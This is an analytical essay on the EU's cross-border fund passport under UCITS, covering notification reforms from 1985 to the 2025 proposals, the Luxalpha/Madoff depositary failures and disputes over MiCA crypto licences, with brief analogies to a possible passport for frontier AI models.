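The Commission had also tried to fix notification. Under its 1998 proposal, managers would notify only their home authority, which would then inform the host authority. The proposal would also have halved the two-month wait where the manager had no branch in the host country. The final directives kept little of this and changed the notification article only slightly.

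UCITS III introduced a simplified prospectus, a short document that managers could use in every member state "without alteration except translation". This was full harmonisation, meaning that member states could not add their own requirements. The ban was of little use because the directive described the contents only in general terms, and member states had not agreed on the details when it took effect in 2004. The European Commission later found that national requirements often added to the common ones, and that the document had become too long and complex for ordinary investors.

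The other new measure was a passport for management companies. Without it, a fund group with funds in Luxembourg, Ireland and France needed a fully staffed management company in each country. The Commission estimated that letting one company manage funds in several countries would save the industry between €381 million and €762 million a year.

The management-company passport failed for funds set up by contract because an unamended article gave each such fund the same home state as its management company. A German fund taken over by a French company would therefore become French. Contractual funds were the most common type in 18 member states and the only type in 13.

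A fund set up as a company has its own registered office, so it could in theory have hired a foreign manager. But governments disagreed about whether UCITS III allowed this. Rouch and Smith report that CESR and the national regulators agreed that, for the time being, every fund would still need a management company in its home state.

Splitting supervision between countries could also leave gaps or duplicate work. Suppose a London company manages a Luxembourg fund and overstates the value of the fund's shares. The British authority supervises the staff who made the mistake, while the Luxembourg authority supervises the fund. Each may assume that the other is checking the valuations, or both may demand the same reports. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2008)458* (2008) cited such gaps and overlaps as a reason to seek CESR's advice before proposing a workable passport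 for management companies. A passport for AI would raise the same problem if one country approved a model and another supervised the company that ran it.

### Guidelines without new powers

Without a new directive, regulators tried to improve notification by agreement. In a speech published by Mondo Visione, Charlie McCreevy, the EU commissioner in charge, promised that CESR's guidelines would curb "escalating demands for documentation". CESR adopted them in June 2006. Besides the rules on refusals and the two-month clock, the guidelines introduced a standard notification letter. Host authorities were to accept a fund's own confirmation that its documents were current, and to publish the national rules that foreign funds had to follow.

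The guidelines were voluntary and could not override national law. CESR's 2005 draft had left seven matters to the member states, including electronic filing, permission to start selling before the two months were up, and the definition of marketing. EFAMA said in its response to a later draft that existing law often limited what the regulators could do, and it urged the Commission to propose a new approach.

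The Commission's 2007 communication, also non-binding, went further on one point, stating that a host authority could not use its own rules to demand documents beyond those on the directive's list, except to check the marketing arrangements. The authority could check the translations. If a local bank sold the fund, the authority had to look first to the bank, not the foreign manager, for compliance with selling rules.

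CESR had promised to check within two years whether its members were applying the guidelines and whether notification had become faster. A later review found that members still applied them unevenly, for instance on electronic filing, according to a CESR statement on Mondo Visione. By then the Commission had concluded that the improvements would remain marginal unless the directive changed. It had also found that several member states already checked marketing after a fund's launch instead of before, some because they considered prior checks too burdensome. This suggests that prior examination was not the only way to protect investors.

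### How much of the fragmentation came from marketing rules?

Notification delayed foreign funds, but other obstacles also kept them out. The European Commission attributed part of the preference for domestic funds to investors' tastes, habit and tax differences, and wrote that slow notification added to the problem.

The strongest rival explanation for the passport's weakness is that banks controlled distribution. In much of Europe, people bought funds at their bank, and the bank mainly sold its own. Such captive channels accounted for 81% of fund distribution in Europe in 2004. A foreign manager could complete every notification and still find no bank willing to offer the fund.

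National figures allow a rough comparison. The European Commission's 2008 assessment gives the shares of sales through retail banks, and its 2006 assessment gives the shares of outside managers' products.

| Country | Share of fund sales through retail banks, end of 2006 | Outside managers' share of money from retail investors, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 65% | 7% |
| Italy | 63% | 12% |
| Germany | 48% | 36% |
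| France | 26% | 12% |
| UK | 8% | 75% |

Access to distributors seems to have mattered more than a few weeks' difference in processing time. Spain typically processed notifications in one month and Britain in two, yet outside managers did far better in Britain, where independent advisers handled half of all sales. France fits this explanation less well, because outsiders had a small share there even though retail banks sold only a quarter of funds. The comparison is also imperfect because an "outside" manager is any firm unconnected to the seller, and may well be domestic.

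Tax and company law explain why European funds stayed small better than notification rules do. Between 2002 and 2005 there were about 2,600 fund mergers within member states and about 112 across borders. Tax authorities often treated a cross-border merger as a sale, so investors could owe tax because their fund had joined another. There was also no common legal procedure for such mergers. Abolishing notification would not have removed either obstacle. The largest estimated losses came from small funds, and even the low estimate of €2 billion was more than forty times the combined direct costs of notification.

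Language is harder to separate from marketing rules, because an Italian saver may prefer a fund with Italian documents whatever the law requires. But the legal duty to translate all of a fund's official documents added costs, especially for managers selling in small countries, who had fewer customers to cover them. One firm expected to save about a third of its notification costs if it had to translate only the short investor document.

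The case against marketing rules is strongest for small managers and small markets. The European Commission found that costly procedures confined smaller firms to the countries that were easiest to enter, and that delays led some managers to give up on small markets. Large firms could absorb the costs. The number of funds on sale in at least three countries rose by half in the three years before the 2006 assessment, even under the old procedure.

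Better statistics might have shown how much each cause contributed. The Commission paid for two studies, but comparable, detailed data did not exist. Changing notification alone, while leaving tax, distribution and language as they were, would have been a useful test. The replacement directive, which member states had to apply from July 2011, overhauled notification but also created a procedure for cross-border mergers and a new document for investors.

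## Repairs to the fund passport since 2011 and what they achieved

The EU replaced the 1985 directive in 2009, and member states had to apply the new one from July 2011. Managers now send their notification file to the home authority. Once the file is complete, the home authority has ten working days to forward it to the host authority, with an attestation that the fund meets the common rules. The manager can start selling the fund in the host state on the day the home authority tells it that the file has been forwarded. The host authority may not demand extra documents or certificates as part of the procedure.

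Suppose the managers of Alzette Shares, the invented Luxembourg fund, complete their file on Monday 7 July. Under the 1985 directive, they would have had to wait until 7 September to start selling in Belgium, Italy and Britain. Under the new procedure, the Luxembourg authority must forward the file by 21 July, and sales can start as soon as it does. If Italian officials notice on 12 August that the fund plans doorstep selling, they can no longer delay the launch. Italy's marketing rules still apply, so the officials can act against the doorstep selling, but only after the launch.

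The 2009 directive also reduced how much funds have to translate. Only the key investor information document, usually two pages long, has to be in a language the host state accepts. The prospectus and reports may be in a language customary in international finance, which in practice means English.

In return, host authorities gained an emergency power they had lacked under the 1985 directive. A host authority with clear grounds for suspecting a breach must first report it to the home authority. If the home authority does too little or takes too long, and the fund continues to harm local investors, the host authority may stop further sales itself. It may also refer the matter to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU body that replaced CESR in 2011.

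But the directive still required local facilities in each host state, set no principles for fees and did not define marketing. It did make host states publish their marketing rules online in a language that foreign managers could read.

### The Commission's 2018 assessment

Seven years later, the European Commission examined what still kept funds from being sold across borders. It used market data, an open consultation, targeted interviews and a survey of managers of 60 randomly chosen funds. Too few managers replied for the survey to be representative, and only 19 answered the consultation's question about where they sold their funds. The evidence on managers' motives is therefore limited, and much of it came from an industry that wanted lighter rules.

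Even so, the replies suggest that the 2009 repair worked. Managers were fairly positive about the initial notification, which had been their main complaint before 2011. They now objected to national marketing rules, compulsory local agents and the procedure for updating a notification, which each host authority still ran in its own way.

The market had also become more integrated. Funds sold only in their home market held 70% of all fund assets at the end of 2016, down from 80% ten years earlier. The Commission counted round-trip funds as domestic, so they did not lower this share.

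The 70% figure makes UCITS look more domestic than they were, because it also covers alternative investment funds (AIFs). These are all funds other than UCITS, such as hedge funds and most property funds. AIFs held 39% of fund assets in 2017, but managers had registered only about 3% of them for sale in three or more member states. AIFs have had their own passport since 2013, but it covers only sales to professional investors. Cross-border funds of both kinds held €4.19 trillion, equal to about 48% of the roughly €8.7 trillion held by all UCITS. The cross-border share of UCITS assets was somewhat lower than that, because some of the cross-border funds were AIFs.

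The pattern is similar by number of funds. In June 2017, 46% of UCITS were on sale only at home, 17% in two countries and 37% in three or more, counting the home state. The share comparable to the 37% in the Commission's 2008 assessment was 20%. The Commission's text describes the 37% as sold in "more than 3" member states, but its table shows that this includes funds sold in exactly three.

The Commission also estimated what it cost to sell one fund in one host state. It lacked a detailed breakdown of costs for individual countries, so these are averages:

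| Cost per fund and host state | One-off | Each year |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice, for a firm with its own lawyers and administrators | €4,297 | €1,146 |
| Legal advice, for a firm that outsources this work | €8,150 | €6,983 |
| Local facilities | €4,930 | €4,930 |
| Regulatory fees | €1,819 | €2,194 |
| Total | €11,046 to €14,899 | €8,270 to €14,107 |

The 11,380 cross-border funds were sold in an average of 5.4 host states each, so the yearly bill came to between €508 million and €867 million. The burden was much heavier for small funds relative to their assets. A €50 million fund sold in five host states would pay at least €41,350 a year, or 0.08% of its assets, while the same sum would be 0.004% of a €1 billion fund.

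Regulatory fees were the smaller part of the cost. Twenty-one member states charged them to foreign funds, and managers complained more about the difficulty of finding out what they owed than about the amounts. Some never received an invoice, although certain host authorities wanted proof of payment before sales began. The Commission found in a statistical analysis that fees had a limited but distinct negative effect on cross-border sales, and that yearly fees discouraged managers more than one-off fees did.

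Local facilities cost more than twice as much as the yearly fees. At least 17 member states required them, although managers and one investor association said investors rarely used them. Denmark also wanted the local agent to act as the fund's legal representative, though Vandamme had thought the 1985 directive ruled this out.

The 2009 directive stopped host authorities from delaying a fund's launch, but a launch without advertising is of limited use. Authorities in Belgium, Bulgaria, Finland, France, Greece, Italy and Spain still checked or approved at least some advertising to ordinary savers before firms could use it. Some managers said this could take up to four months, while the authorities said it usually took a few days and never more than 15. The Commission reported both accounts but did not settle which was right.

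Small countries fared worst. Nineteen managers in the consultation sold funds in Germany, but only two sold in Latvia or Lithuania. Average fund fees were 2.72% in Estonia, where investors could choose from 1,918 funds, and 1.59% in France, where they had 39,822. The Commission thought weak competition might explain part of the gap, but acknowledged that the two markets differed in many other ways.

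Marketing rules were only one cause. Respondents rated tax about as important, and the Commission also listed banks' control of distribution and savers' preference for familiar local products. The reform addressed none of these three. The Commission projected that if cross-border funds grew 1% faster than before, the number of UCITS on sale across the member states would be only 0.5% higher after five years.

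### The 2019 reform

The EU adopted a directive and a regulation on cross-border distribution in 2019, and most of their rules took effect in August 2021. A host state can no longer require a fund to have a physical presence there or to appoint a local agent to deal with investors. The manager must still process orders, handle complaints and supply information in the local language, but can do all of this online.

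National authorities must publish their marketing rules and fees, and ESMA provides links to them in one place. The 2009 directive had already required states to publish their marketing rules, but nine years later managers were still paying lawyers to find them. Fees must be consistent with the overall cost of the authority's work, but the regulation sets no maximum.

A host authority may still ask to see advertising in advance. It has ten working days to request changes, and it may not make this check a condition for selling the fund. Advertising must be fair, clear and not misleading in every member state. The reform defined "pre-marketing", the testing of investors' interest before a launch, but only for AIFs. Member states continued to decide what counted as marketing a UCITS.

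The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2018) predicted savings of at least €306 million a year for existing cross-border funds. These funds were paying about €303 million for local facilities, on the Commission's averages, which is almost exactly the predicted saving. Asset managers supported lowering barriers but disagreed about whether new legislation was the best way to do it. Most national authorities preferred to avoid legislation and wanted to keep their powers as host authorities to protect investors.

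### Stable rules and two dominant home states

The 2019 regulation requires ESMA to report on national marketing rules every two years (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA publishes report on cross border marketing of funds*, 2026). The reports rely on questionnaires, so they contain national authorities' descriptions of their own rules. They do not measure managers' costs, and nobody has yet shown whether the €306 million was saved.

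ESMA published its first report in 2021. According to the law firm Maples' *ESMA report on marketing requirements and communications under CBDF regulation*, some states still had extra national requirements, but very few authorities checked advertising before or after use. In its second report, in 2023, ESMA found that the new rules had made national law more uniform. Few authorities checked advertising in advance, but a growing number checked it afterwards. Advertising was thus beginning to shift from prior to later checks, as the notification file had under the 2009 directive.

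The third report, published in January 2026, found no significant changes in national marketing rules since 2023 (ESMA, 2026). The law firm Harneys' *Cross-Border fund marketing* (2026) links this stability to the harmonisation that followed the 2019 reform. A less favourable interpretation is that the reform had achieved what it could by 2023 and the remaining national differences have persisted. The finding is consistent with both interpretations, because rules can be stable whether or not they are uniform.

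ESMA also published notification statistics for the first time. Luxembourg sent 59% of all cross-border notifications, Ireland 30% and all the other states together 11%. These figures combine UCITS (56% of notifications) and AIFs (44%), so they do not show each state's share of UCITS notifications alone. But even if every notification from the other states had concerned a UCITS, Luxembourg and Ireland would still have sent 45 of every 56 UCITS notifications, or about 80%.

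Notification counts also don't measure how many funds are sold abroad or how much money they attract. A fund that enters ten countries generates ten notifications, whether it attracts €1 million or €1 billion. Luxembourg funds are unusually likely to be sold in other member states. In 2018 the European Commission cited figures that ESMA had collected for an earlier study, which showed that 85% of UCITS based in Luxembourg were on sale in other member states, compared with 5% of German ones. Five member states reported that none of their UCITS were.

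This concentration is not necessarily a failure, since a Spanish manager can set up a fund in Luxembourg and compete from there, and the Luxembourg authority gains experience that a regulator with a dozen funds could not match. But it leaves savers in 25 countries largely dependent on two home authorities. Approvals under a frontier AI passport would probably be at least as concentrated, because so few governments can test the models.

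### The case that UCITS succeeded

The fund passport has been a success by most commercial measures. According to the European Commission, which described UCITS as a strong brand that investors recognise worldwide, UCITS assets rose from €3.4 trillion at the end of 2001 to €8.7 trillion in June 2017. By then managers had registered 5,897 UCITS, or 23% of the total, in more than five countries. They chose to pay the costs of each extra country, so they must have expected the passport to be worth having.

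The passport also gave investors a product with known limits. A saver in Lisbon who buys an Irish UCITS doesn't have to read Irish law to know that the fund must spread its investments and buy back its units. Host states kept their marketing rules throughout this growth, which suggests that such rules don't make a passport worthless.

The figures do not show how much of the growth the passport caused, because rising share prices increase fund assets even if nobody sells a unit abroad. The passport was also supposed to bring economies of scale, but these had largely failed to appear by 2016. That year the EU had 58,125 funds of all kinds and the United States had 15,415, although the American market was larger. The average European fund was therefore less than a quarter the size of the average American one, hardly better than the fifth that the Commission had reported ten years before.

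Investors in European equity funds paid 1.27% a year, twice the 0.63% that Americans paid. Even with more competition, they might not have received the whole saving. One study cited by the Commission found that American funds cut management fees when similar funds entered the market, but that higher distribution fees cancelled out the benefit to investors.

The favourable case is strongest for large managers who sell from Luxembourg or Ireland into the bigger markets, and weakest for small funds and small countries, where fewer sales must cover the cost of each additional set of national requirements.

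### The December 2025 proposals

The Commission tried again on 4 December 2025 with its market integration and supervision package, which also covers stock exchanges and the institutions that settle trades. The European Commission's slide presentation *Savings and Investments Union Package on Markets Integration and Supervision* (2025) sets out the main changes for funds. A manager would name the host states when applying for authorisation and would gain access to them as soon as the home authority approved the fund. New funds would no longer go through a separate notification stage.

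The package would also move common rules on marketing into a regulation, which applies directly and so leaves member states no implementing law to gold-plate. Host states' discretion would shrink further on most of the subjects that managers had complained about in 2018:

| Subject | National practice in 2018 | Since August 2021 | Proposed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local facilities | At least 17 states required them | No physical presence required; online service is enough | Ban on compulsory local physical agents |
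| Advertising | Seven states checked some of it in advance | Authorities may ask to see it first, but cannot make this a condition for selling the fund | No notification in advance |
| Fees | 21 states charged them, by different methods | Fees must be consistent with costs, and authorities must publish them | Clearer information on fees and charges |
| Changes to a notified fund | Procedures differed between host states | One month's notice to the home and host authorities | Shorter notice of material changes, and none for new share classes |
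| Leaving a market | Some states had no procedure; five required a public notice first | A common procedure, with an offer to buy back investors' units | Fewer barriers to withdrawal |

A share class is a version of a fund that differs in, for example, its charges or currency. Only the short investor document would need translating. The proposed ban on local agents repeats much of what the 2019 directive was meant to achieve, which suggests that some host states had found grounds to keep requiring them.

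The package would also strengthen ESMA's convergence powers, which it uses to make national authorities apply common rules in the same way. ESMA would coordinate when home and host authorities disagreed, and its procedures for mediation and for breaches of EU law would improve. It would gain new powers to suspend activities and would review the supervision of large fund groups every year.

ESMA would not supervise the funds or their managers directly. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2025) rejected that option, concluding that the extra benefits would not outweigh the extra costs. It also rejected leaving all supervision with national authorities and only improving coordination between them, because this would not solve the problems it had identified. Its preferred package gives ESMA direct supervision of the most important exchanges and settlement institutions,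 and of crypto-asset firms.

### Where the negotiations stand

National governments have accepted faster access more readily than central supervision. In June 2026, the Council of the EU's *Cyprus Presidency's Progress Report on the Market Integration and Supervision Package* described broad support for granting the passport on authorisation. Governments had also reached a compromise under which advertising would follow common requirements on content and format, and host authorities would keep the power to check it after use. Governments had not decided whether those requirements should be detailed rules or general principles, or which material would count as a marketing communication.

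Other parts of the fund package were more contentious. Several governments objected to the Commission's proposal to let a fund appoint a depositary from any member state instead of only its home state. As one alternative, the Council of the EU's *Presidency Steering Note on the Market Integration and Supervision Package* (July 2026) suggested widening an existing exception for countries with few depositaries. For ESMA's annual review of large fund groups, it mentioned less frequent reviews or "coordination colleges", in which the national authorities concerned would work together.

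Finance ministers agreed their position on 9 October (Council of the EU, *Savings and investments union*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026) reports that they supported moving supervision of the most significant cross-border exchanges and settlement institutions to ESMA. Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, a newsletter from a Brussels lobbying firm, argued that they had weakened the package to protect national control. He pointed out that Germany's regulator would continue to supervise Deutsche Börse. National authorities would also be able to pause most decisions by ESMA's new executive board.

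According to the June Council of the EU report, many governments that resist centralisation believe that national authorities know their local markets better, and fear that two layers of supervision would duplicate work and increase costs. Some also asked who would pay in a crisis. If a clearing house, which stands between the buyers and sellers of securities, got into trouble, national governments would still have much of the responsibility for rescuing it, so these governments did not want ESMA to take the key decisions without them. This argument is weaker for funds, whose investors normally bear the losses themselves.

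There was also a legal objection. Governments asked the Council's lawyers whether some of ESMA's proposed powers were compatible with the Court of Justice's *Meroni* case law. In the 1958 *Meroni* judgment, the Court limited how far EU institutions may delegate discretionary powers to other bodies. It was therefore legally safer for ESMA to apply precise criteria than to make broad policy choices.

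Financial centres also have business to protect. Luxembourg sends 59% of fund notifications, so it has an obvious interest in keeping its own authority in charge. Tageblatt's *Risiko scheint einstweilen gebannt* (2026) reported that the Commission's plans carried some risk for Luxembourg's financial centre, but that a compromise paper from the Council presidency appeared to have averted it for now. Austria supported the October compromise although it did not meet all Austrian concerns, according to a ministry statement in APA-OTS's *Marterbauer* (2026).

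Some firms want more centralised supervision. Srinivasan (2026, *Euronext-led industry group urges stronger ESMA powers in EU supervision reform*) reported that a group led by the exchange operator Euronext had criticised the Council's compromise and called for ESMA to take over supervision of significant cross-border market infrastructure within a year. Euronext runs exchanges in several countries, so it would have fewer supervisors to deal with.

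The European Parliament's economic committee moved in the same direction on 7 December. It adopted the main regulation by 38 votes to 8, according to Asset Servicing Times' *ECON votes to adopt MISP*, and supported placing all EU clearing houses and central securities depositories under ESMA. Paperjam's *Le Parlement européen veut élargir les pouvoirs de l’Esma* reports that this goes beyond the compromise Luxembourg's finance minister, Gilles Roth, had defended and starts a dispute over the depositary passport. The committee also approved a mandate for talks with the Council, according to the EPP Group's *Build a real European capital market for European companies*. EU leaders had asked for a final agreement by the end of 2026, which left negotiators just over three weeks.

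## Home authorities that host states did not trust: Luxalpha and crypto-asset licences

Host states weakened the fund passport by demanding too much. A passport can also fail if the home authority does not check products carefully enough, because every host state must then admit a product it may consider unsafe. The EU has had two public disputes of this kind, one over Luxembourg funds that lost their investors' money to the American fraudster Bernard Madoff and the other over a Maltese licence for a crypto-asset firm.

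### A fund whose manager also held its assets

Luxalpha was a Luxembourg fund company with a UCITS authorisation. Its depositary was the Luxembourg subsidiary of the Swiss bank UBS. The fund invested about 95% of its money with Madoff, according to Business Standard, and reported net assets of $1.4 billion in November 2008. On 11 December the news broke that Madoff's New York brokerage was a Ponzi scheme. By April 2009 about €38.8 million remained, less than 4% of the reported assets at the exchange rates of the time.

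A depositary, which holds a fund's securities separately from its manager, is supposed to make such a fraud difficult. If a manager claims that the fund owns 10,000 shares in a company, the depositary should be able to find them. Depositaries often delegate part of this work to another firm, a sub-custodian. They sometimes have to, because many emerging markets require a local custodian to hold local shares (CESR 2009).

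An impact assessment by the European Commission (2012) describes a fund that lost about $1.4 billion after delegating both the management and the custody of its investments to Madoff's entities. Madoff's business could therefore both report buying shares and confirm that it held them. The 1985 directive prohibited one company from being both manager and depositary, but it did not apply this rule to the firms to which managers and depositaries delegated their work.

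Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, had approved Luxalpha without knowing about this arrangement. According to the CSSF's *The Madoff case* (2009), the authorisation files of Luxalpha and two other affected funds mentioned neither Madoff's firm nor the several functions it performed. The regulator approved each fund's prospectus and articles of incorporation but did not receive the operating agreements between the firms involved. The CSSF was defending its own record, and its account does not explain why officials never asked who would actually hold the assets. An AI regulator that relied on a developer's own documents could miss a dangerous arrangement in the same way.

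### How much a depositary had to answer for

The directive made depositaries liable for failing to perform their duties, but left the details to the law of the home state. Delegation did not affect this liability. The directive did not define "safekeeping", so states disagreed about what the depositary had promised to do.

Suppose Alzette Shares, the invented Luxembourg fund, owns €40 million of Brazilian shares. Its depositary entrusts them to a custodian in São Paulo, whose director sells them and disappears. Some regulators thought the depositary owed nothing if it could prove that it had chosen and monitored the custodian carefully. Others thought it had to replace the €40 million however careful it had been. CESR reported that national approaches ranged between these extremes, and its members agreed that the situation was "no longer tenable".

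They disagreed on which rule to adopt. A minority wanted depositaries to bear the whole risk, at least for funds sold to ordinary savers. But depositaries would then raise their fees or buy insurance, and investors would ultimately pay. Under the more lenient rule, investors would bear some of the risk, and the prospectus would have to include a warning about it.

Funds Europe contrasted Luxembourg with France. Luxembourg's guidelines treated safekeeping as a duty of "surveillance", while French courts decided in April 2009 that depositaries had to return the assets. The French decision followed the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers, not the Madoff fraud.

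In May 2009 the CSSF wrote that Luxembourg civil law also obliged a depositary to return assets, unless a valid contractual clause said otherwise. According to Hedgeweek, UBS said it had taken over Luxalpha from another custodian on the express condition that it would not have to compensate investors. If that condition was valid, investors could lose their protection through a contract they had not signed.

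The regulator could discipline the bank, but only the courts could award compensation. In February 2009 the CSSF found that UBS's poor due diligence was a "serious breach" of the bank's supervisory duty and gave it three months to put adequate staff and procedures in place. In May the CSSF accepted that UBS had done so.

### What foreign investors could recover

Investors brought more than 100 cases in Luxembourg against UBS and its local units, according to InvestmentNews' *UBS unit facing forgery probe on Bernie Madoff funds*. In March 2010 a Luxembourg court rejected the claims of an initial group, ruling that they had to go through the fund's liquidators. Lawyers quoted in The Irish Times' *Court rules against Madoff investors* thought this route would hurt UBS less than individual claims, partly because investors might not get full compensation.

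The Luxembourg Court of Appeal largely confirmed this approach in July 2014, according to the law firm Arendt's *Madoff fraud* (2014). The court held that shareholders of a Luxembourg UCITS had no direct claim against the depositary under the country's fund law. The investor in that case, a French company that managed another fund, had bought Luxalpha shares in December 2006 and asked for its money back on 12 December 2008, the day after the fraud became public.

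There is a good argument for making investors claim together, since the fund owned the assets and individual lawsuits might have let the fastest investors take most of the available money. But the rule left French investors dependent on liquidators in Luxembourg to pursue the bank. French officials could do little to help because they had not authorised the fund and did not supervise its depositary.

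### How other governments responded

France's finance minister, Christine Lagarde, wrote to the EU commissioner Charlie McCreevy on 12 January 2009. According to Mondo Visione, she wrote that member states treated depositaries differently, which could lead to intolerable differences in investor protection. A summary of a Financial Times report by Chung and Hollinger describes the letter as a thinly disguised attack on Luxembourg's regulators.

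French investors had entrusted more than €1 billion to Luxembourg depositaries, according to Agence Europe. Luxembourg's prime minister, Jean-Claude Juncker, replied that French and Luxembourg law did not differ in how they protected investors. He nevertheless supported efforts to make national interpretations uniform.

The European Commission initially avoided blaming Luxembourg. In January 2009 it wrote in *Responsibilities Of UCITS Depositaries*, a set of questions and answers, that the problem seemed to be less "improper implementation" than principles that were unclear in their application. By July, according to Mondo Visione, McCreevy was saying that states had transposed the requirements "in very diverging ways".

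When the fraud came to light, the directive that would speed up notifications from 2011 was almost finished. It left the depositary rules largely unchanged because the Commission had considered them clear enough. The Commission decided to deal with depositaries separately instead of reopening the negotiations.

That took until 2014, when the EU adopted the UCITS V directive. Member states had to apply it from March 2016, more than seven years after the fraud. A depositary must now replace any security lost from its custody, or pay its value, unless it can prove that an external event beyond its reasonable control caused the loss. It is equally liable if a sub-custodian loses the security, and it cannot contract out of this liability. In the Brazilian example, the depositary would have to replace the €40 million of shares.

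UCITS V also lets investors claim directly against the depositary, provided this does not lead to double compensation or unequal treatment. It extends the ban on combining management with custody to sub-custodians. According to Parltrack's summary, only central banks, banks and other authorised firms with sufficient capital may serve as depositaries.

France thus obtained a stricter rule for every home state, but no power to inspect foreign depositaries. Its own marketing rules would hardly have helped, because French officials could have demanded a better translation or a local paying agent without discovering that Madoff's firm held the assets. Harmonising the depositary's liability addressed the weakness that the fraud had exposed, but host states still had to trust the home authority to enforce the rules.

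### The crypto-asset passport

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, or MiCA, has applied to crypto-asset service providers since 30 December 2024. These firms run trading platforms, hold customers' crypto-assets or provide related services such as advice. A provider licensed by one member state can operate in all 27.

The crypto-asset passport attaches to the firm, not to a product as under UCITS. Notification works much as it has for funds since 2011, except that the firm can start 15 days after submitting its information even if it has heard nothing from the home authority. Host authorities have an emergency power similar to the one under UCITS, which they may use only after the home authority's measures have failed.

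Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, the president of France's financial regulator, the AMF, feared that firms were looking for countries with looser standards so they could enter the EU market quickly, according to CryptoSlate's *France moves to block crypto firms despite MiCA licenses*. An online exchange can serve French customers from almost anywhere, so it can choose its home state more freely than a company that needs a factory.

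### ESMA's review of a Maltese licence

In July 2025, ESMA published a peer review of how Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, had authorised and begun to supervise one crypto-asset provider. The review committee found that the MFSA had a good level of resources and supervisory engagement but could improve how it assessed applications, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025). Sikder (2025) reported in *ESMA Reviews Malta’s CASP Licensing, Flags Gaps in Crypto Oversight* that the MFSA had licensed the provider before resolving some of the problems with its application.

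An authority has most influence over a firm that is still waiting for its licence. Once the firm has its passport, it can take on customers across the EU while the authority is still pressing it to improve. The committee found it "unclear" why the MFSA had not made the firm remedy "key deficiencies" before authorising it, according to Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation*.

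The Maltese authority emphasised the better findings, saying that it was "largely meeting expectations" overall and pointing to its experience under a national crypto law of 2018 (MFSA, 2025). PwC's *Malta sets the standard* (2025) notes that Malta fully met expectations for its supervisory setup and resources, and largely met them for its supervisory reviews and use of powers. These grades don't contradict the criticism, because a well-staffed authority can still grant a licence too early. ESMA also asked all national authorities to pay particular attention to certain aspects of authorisation, so it evidently did not regard the risks as purely Maltese.

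### France, Italy and Austria ask for a central supervisor

On 15 September 2025 the AMF and its Austrian and Italian counterparts jointly asked for stronger rules, drawing on experience from MiCA's first months, according to the AMF's *The French, Austrian and Italian markets authorities call for a stronger European* (2025). They wanted ESMA to take over supervision of major crypto firms because countries were applying the rules differently. They also wanted firms to undergo independent cybersecurity audits before authorisation and regularly afterwards, as the law firm Ashurst explains.

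As with Luxalpha, part of the weakness lay in the common rules, not only in the national authorities. According to the position paper by the AMF, FMA and Consob, the Commission had taken the view that MiCA did not allow authorities to require cybersecurity certification when they authorised a firm. Even a strict home authority therefore could not have insisted on it.

The AMF also warned that it might contest passports granted elsewhere. It had not yet refused one, despite CryptoSlate's headline. MiCA gives a host authority no vote on another state's licence, so a refusal would have been legally risky. But the threat alone could make a firm doubt whether a Maltese licence would guarantee untroubled access to French customers.

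Malta opposed central supervision the next day, according to Reuters' *Malta's financial regulator opposes push to centralise EU crypto supervision* (2025). The MFSA (2025) said MiCA had applied for only nine months, too short a time to judge it. In *Fixing European Oversight*, the authority's head of supervision, Buttigieg (2026), argued for making national supervision more consistent instead of transferring it to a single EU authority.

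The Commission went further than the three regulators had asked. In December 2025, as part of its wider financial markets package, it proposed moving the supervision of all crypto-asset service providers to ESMA, according to Arendt's *Market Integration Package*. The European Central Bank welcomed this in an opinion quoted by CoinGeek. But according to a Council of the EU paper, a broad majority of finance ministers meeting on 5 May 2026 wanted ESMA to supervise only significant providers.

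| Date | Who took the position | Crypto firms ESMA would supervise |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | French, Austrian and Italian regulators | Major providers |
| December 2025 | European Commission | All providers |
| October 2026 | National finance ministers | At first, only the most significant cross-border providers |
| December 2026 | European Parliament's economic committee | Significant providers, after a transitional period under national authorities |

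The ministers' version would cover an estimated ten to fifteen firms, according to Mulder. Agence Europe reported that Luxembourg's finance minister, Gilles Roth, had earlier called the efficiency gains from direct supervision "highly questionable". By early December 2026, however, the ministers and Parliament's committee both favoured central supervision of the significant firms.

A size threshold would address only part of the problem. The largest firms would have the same supervisor wherever they were based, but a small provider with a weak application could still get its licence from a national authority. It would come under ESMA only after it had grown, when it might already have customers in many countries.

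### Who gains and who bears the losses

The economic case against relying on home authorities is that the home state gains jobs, taxes and fees from a firm whose failure would mostly harm people elsewhere. If the customers of a Maltese-licensed exchange were spread across the EU in proportion to population, about one in 800 would live in Malta.

Suppose a more thorough examination of the exchange would cost €200,000 and reduce customers' expected losses by €1 million. The EU as a whole would gain €800,000. But Maltese residents would save only about €1,250, so a government that considered only its own residents would not pay for the examination. If the government made the exchange pay instead, the exchange might apply in a country that examined applicants less thoroughly.

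Reputation pushes the other way, because Luxembourg's fund industry depends on foreign investors and would lose business if they stopped trusting its funds. But buyers can punish a careless home state only if they hear about its failures, and Luxalpha's problems stayed hidden until the money was gone. A home state benefits from attracting a firm much sooner than it suffers any damage to its reputation.

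Host states cannot check how well a home authority does its work, so they have reason to worry even about a good one. They can respond by adding local requirements, as they did with fund notifications, or by pressing for stricter common rules or a central supervisor. Extra requirements are the easiest for a state to introduce on its own, but they burden both sound and unsound firms.

The evidence that Luxembourg and Malta were laxer is mixed. The CSSF found that UBS, as a Luxembourg depositary, had failed in its duties, and its order that UBS provide adequate staff and procedures suggests that earlier supervision had missed serious defects. But according to Mondo Visione, depositaries had entrusted assets to Madoff's entities for only four UCITS out of some 30,000 funds. A count of exposed frauds may miss other weak approvals, but it gives no sign that such failures were common.

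Austria's supervisor was involved as well as Luxembourg's. According to the CSSF, the Madoff-linked fund Herald (Lux) was promoted and managed by Bank Medici, an Austrian bank. Austria's financial regulator withdrew the bank's authorisation in May 2009, more than five months after the fraud became public. In 2025 it was one of the three regulators that called for central supervision of crypto firms.

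The evidence about Malta is also limited. ESMA examined only one authorisation and found it deficient. This does not show how Malta's other licences compare with French or Austrian ones, or that Malta was lenient in order to attract business. The critics had commercial interests of their own, since the AMF listed the competitiveness of European firms among the aims of the joint proposals.

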